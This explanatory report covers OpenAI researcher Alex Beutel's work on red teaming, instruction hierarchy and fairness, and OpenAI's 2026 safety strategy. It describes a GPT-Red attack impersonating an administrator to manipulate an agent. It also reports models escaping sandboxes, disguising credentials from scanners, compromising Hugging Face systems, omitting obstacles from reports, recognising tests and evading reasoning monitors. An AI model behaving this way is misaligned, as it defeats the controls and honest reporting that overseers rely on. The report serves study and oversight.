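For unsafe answers, the full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than the success-only attacker's, but its style score was almost ten times as high. The results varied considerably between training runs, and the attackers mostly ignored their assigned goals. The two methods with repeated attempts succeeded only 3% of the time on the goal-specific questions, and the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time. The 79% therefore counts unsafe answers of any kind. In this experiment, R_success was the average of the goal-specific score and a general moderation score, so an attacker could earn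 half of it while ignoring the goal. The injection experiment used only the goal-specific questions and did not have this problem.

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may also learn to exploit the grader instead of the target model. Automatic grading can be unreliable. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), people confirmed only 19 of 312 failures that an automated system had flagged. That study used a different method, so its error rate does not apply to the 2024 results, but the finding is a good reason to have people check a sample.

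OpenAI has since pursued the same aim on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. Beutel gave feedback on the paper but is not an author. Two of its authors, Eric Wallace and Kai Xiao, had worked with him on the hierarchy.

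GPT-Red trains at the same time as the models it attacks. It gets a reward for a valid attack, and a defending model gets one for resisting and finishing its original task. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red again settled on a narrow set of tricks, but against many defenders it learned to look for each one's weak point. Its attacks vary because its opponents do, whereas the method in Beutel's paper rewarded variety directly.

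OpenAI tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red also cancelled another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resists prompt injection much better than earlier models. In simulated attacks through third-party text, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own chain of thought, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction hierarchy without an attacker like GPT-Red.

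GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the group of attacks and tasks, in tests that OpenAI kept out of training. Grading errors may account for some of the failures. GPT-Red wrote most of the attacks in these tests, and GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote for a 2025 competition, but they could not adapt their attacks to it. The authors say that robustness "remains far from solved". Their figures date from July 2026 and cover no model later than GPT-5.6.

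### Comparing answers when only the name changes

A chatbot can also treat people badly without being attacked. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a user's name affected ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can store the name and use it in later conversations, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. Research on algorithmic bias had mostly dealt with decisions such as hiring, but a chatbot's user is more likely to be writing a CV than screening job applicants.

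The researchers took the first message from a real chat and generated answers to it under different names. Some names were typical of women or men, and others of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. Social scientists have long sent employers identical applications under different names to test for bias. Beutel had worked on this type of comparison at Google, where he co-wrote a 2019 paper on counterfactual fairness in text classifiers.

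In one example, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can refer to a field of education or of engineering. ChatGPT's choice between the two varied with the name. But it also gives different answers when nothing has changed, so a single pair of answers proves little. If both men and women got education projects half the time, a quarter of random pairs would give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter would do the reverse. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

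net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this case the net rate is zero, as it should be, because the name makes no difference.

GPT-4o judged the pairs of answers. When the researchers told it which group had received each answer, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did when they swapped the groups. They then withheld that information and asked which way of matching the answers to the groups, if any, would be a harmful stereotype. They also presented each pair in both orders.

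Using a model as the judge helped protect privacy too. The data included about 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT Plus users, and the team removed personal details before the analysis. GPT-4o processed the private chats, and the researchers worked with totals. The human raters who checked GPT-4o's judgements saw only chats from public collections.

On random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models. It was higher for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% on that task, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The study found no significant differences in answer quality, such as accuracy or clarity.

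In GPT-4o mini, gender stereotypes were roughly twice as common when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's written profile. Training had a larger effect than the source of the name. On tasks where they had seen bias, the researchers compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, and the final versions were about 3 to 12 times less biased. Other changes made after supervised fine-tuning may have contributed to the reduction.

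The gender results are the most reliable. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating for gender, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For comparisons with White names, the correlation was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain, particularly for Hispanic users. Using Llama and Claude models as judges did not substantially improve agreement with human ratings overall.

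Because the method changes only the name, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. But a chatbot can also infer things about people from their dialect, spelling or choice of subject, all of which the method holds constant. The paper cites other research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with limited English, a bias that changing the name would not reveal. The study covers only English prompts, two genders, four racial groups and mostly American data on names. It also examines only the first answer, so it cannot show whether small differences grow over a long conversation.

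### Oversight and interpretability

Beutel's responsibilities in June 2026 also included oversight and interpretability, but he has published much less on them. His closest work to oversight research is a monitor in the IH-Challenge paper, a second model that reads the conversation and checks whether the answer follows the order of priority. The monitor reduced the human testers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% and slowed the progress of an attacking model. However, Guo and colleagues found that, on fixed sets of attacks, most of the extra safeguards they tried did little for the retrained model, and some made it less robust. Neither Beutel's CV of May 2025 nor the selection of papers on his website a year later includes an OpenAI paper on interpretability, though his teams may have published some without him as an author.

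## How the research fits OpenAI's public safety strategy

Beutel's published methods mostly change how a model behaves. OpenAI's stated safety strategy depends on that, but also on limiting what a model can access, monitoring what it does and stopping it when something goes wrong. His papers include little work on these other measures.

### Learning from release and protecting in layers

OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*, written when its o1 model was new, that it once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as people at most tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It believed the only way to prepare was to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities called for, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It concludes that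 the way to make the next system safe is iterative deployment, which means releasing the current one and learning from how people use it.

Some of the papers Beutel co-wrote rely on this kind of learning. The safe-completions tests and the study of users' names both used real ChatGPT prompts. Invented prompts would have been a poor substitute because nobody knew beforehand how often a name would affect an answer.

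OpenAI's other main principle is defence in depth, which means combining several protections with different weaknesses so that an accident could happen only if all of them failed. In training, OpenAI tries to teach models core safety values and make them better at handling conflicting instructions, more reliable under uncertainty and more resistant to hostile input. Outside the model, it adds monitoring, information security and intelligence from public sources.

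OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety strategy with four layers. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. Sandboxing limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach. Blocking safeguards stop dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring checks for unusual behaviour so that people can step in.

A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains how the balance between the layers shifts. While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Employees then try the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the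 company's Slack messages and source code. At that point alignment matters more, and so do classifiers that flag dangerous content. After public release, OpenAI has to deal with users who want the model to do harm, so it also investigates suspicious accounts.

Beutel's methods therefore matter most in the last two stages. A model in research may not have finished its safety training. The table matches his work with the parts of the strategy. Many of the matches are inferences, because OpenAI describes most of those parts in general terms.

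| Part of the strategy | Nearest work by Beutel and his co-authors | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching safety values | Deliberative alignment; safe-completions; rule-based rewards | OpenAI cites its use of o1's reasoning to improve o1's own alignment, which is deliberative alignment in all but name. It has confirmed that GPT-5 used safe-completions. The link to rule-based rewards is inference |
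| Handling conflicting instructions | Instruction hierarchy; IH-Challenge | OpenAI's wording matches the subject of both papers, and it trained GPT-5.1 on the hierarchy |
| Reliability under uncertainty | HealthBench, as a test | Inference |
| Resisting hostile input | Automated red teaming | Inference |
| Sandboxing | None | – |
| Blocking safeguards | The monitor in IH-Challenge | Inference from a similar design |
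| Monitoring | Deliberative alignment, indirectly | Inference |

OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it states any intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Deliberative alignment may make monitoring easier because its judge doesn't reward reasoning for looking innocent, but its fine-tuning stage does shape the reasoning directly.

OpenAI also offers greater capabilities to vetted users through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. Professionals who need more than the general answer a safe-completion gives could apply for access to these. First-person fairness fits better with OpenAI's broader commitment to measuring risks before deciding what to do about them, since it doesn't belong to any one layer.

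### Agents, health and Beutel's own views

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper that Beutel co-wrote in his first months at OpenAI, divides responsibility among the developer of the model, the company that builds and runs the agent, and the user. The authors want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

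"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that the developers, deployers and users of AI agents check whether an agent suits its task, restrict what it can do and require a person's approval for consequential actions. It says an agent should have cautious defaults, such as asking when it is unsure what the user wants, and should leave a readable record of its work. The paper also recommends automatic monitoring, a way to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and a reliable way to switch it off. OpenAI's current safeguards resemble several of these proposals. For example, OpenAI employees who use Codex, the company's coding agent, must by default use a reviewer that sends risky operations back to them.

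*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 doctors. A grader checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation, much as in rule-based rewards. The criteria cover usefulness as well as harm, so a model can lose points for leaving out advice a patient needs.

Beutel's own views on strategy are harder to establish. His CV lists the two "Practical Robustness" talks and "Toward Safe and Robust AGI", which he gave at a Netflix workshop on recommendation and search in May 2024. It gives only titles, venues and dates, which don't show how dangerous he thinks AGI might be or whether he agrees with iterative deployment.

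Beutel's signature on *Pacing the Frontier* is firmer evidence of his views, but it shows only that he supports developing pacing tools, not when he thinks anyone should use them. None of this establishes his view on catastrophic risk, and neither does OpenAI's policy.

### The strategy under strain in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work unattended for very long periods. During limited use by employees, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so. In another case, it disguised a credential so that a security scanner would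 not recognise it.

The GitHub case began as the kind of conflict the instruction hierarchy should settle, because the model followed a stranger's text over the user's order. But nobody had planted that text as an attack, and the more serious problem was that the model spent an hour getting around a barrier. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and a model can't prioritize instructions it has lost track of.

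OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, since each step can look acceptable when the sequence is not. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed.

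This was iterative deployment working more or less as intended, because few people had access and OpenAI could stop. The Hugging Face incident, also in July, was much worse. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to test their full abilities, so refusal training would not have been the main protection. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had no plans to release the model mainly responsible.

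OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had halted reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run.

The sandbox failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, so one layer caught what another had missed, as the strategy requires. A person began checking three minutes later, but the response was still slow, taking two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

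Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Critics of the July reorganisation had feared that the safety team would lose its power to block a product. This decision is evidence against that fear, though it is only one case. A check before public release also could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

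GPT-6.2 Astra's results were more mixed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

Better refusals would not fix this. The user has asked for something harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse, and no outsider has slipped in an instruction. What the user lacks is an honest account of the work. A reward like the one for safe-completions could even encourage the omission if the grader saw only the final report. Here are some invented scores:

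| Report to the user | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that a file was missing | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Leaves out the missing file | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Training on these scores would favour the second report. The grader could score the first higher only by comparing each report with a record of what the model did. Halstead and Westover's test of o1's false claims pointed to a similar weakness, though the cause in GPT-6.2 Astra may be different. Adding instructions in Codex, a measure outside training, substantially reduced the omissions.

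A more troubling finding for the strategy is that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was under evaluation, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Defence in depth works best when the layers fail independently, and a model that can both recognise a test and evade a monitor weakens two of them at once. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses this awareness as an issue for fixed tests. The company combines such tests with monitoring and with adversarial auditing, which deliberately stress-tests a model's alignment.

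### Robinson's criticism and the outside assessors

David Robinson, who co-wrote the fairness paper and the white paper on agents with Beutel and had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026. He explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) summarises. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the inevitable failures become more dangerous as the technology becomes more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its AI from going rogue in testing. He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

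The pauses and the shelved model support OpenAI's reply but do not address Robinson's main objection, which is to iterative deployment itself. Learning from failures is a good policy only while the failures are small enough to recover from, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

OpenAI accepts some of this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its long-term model is the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But it treats that standard as an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. OpenAI and Robinson seem to disagree less about the ideal than about how much training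 should go ahead before anyone meets it.

OpenAI has also let outsiders examine some of its work. Apollo Research, which had earlier helped OpenAI test training against scheming, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo said that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's announcement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

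| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run that existing tests and monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
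| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again, which is particularly relevant after the GPT-6.2 Astra results.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI told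 NPR that the industry has no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

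The limits on publication may matter more than the limits on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it, even though an internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
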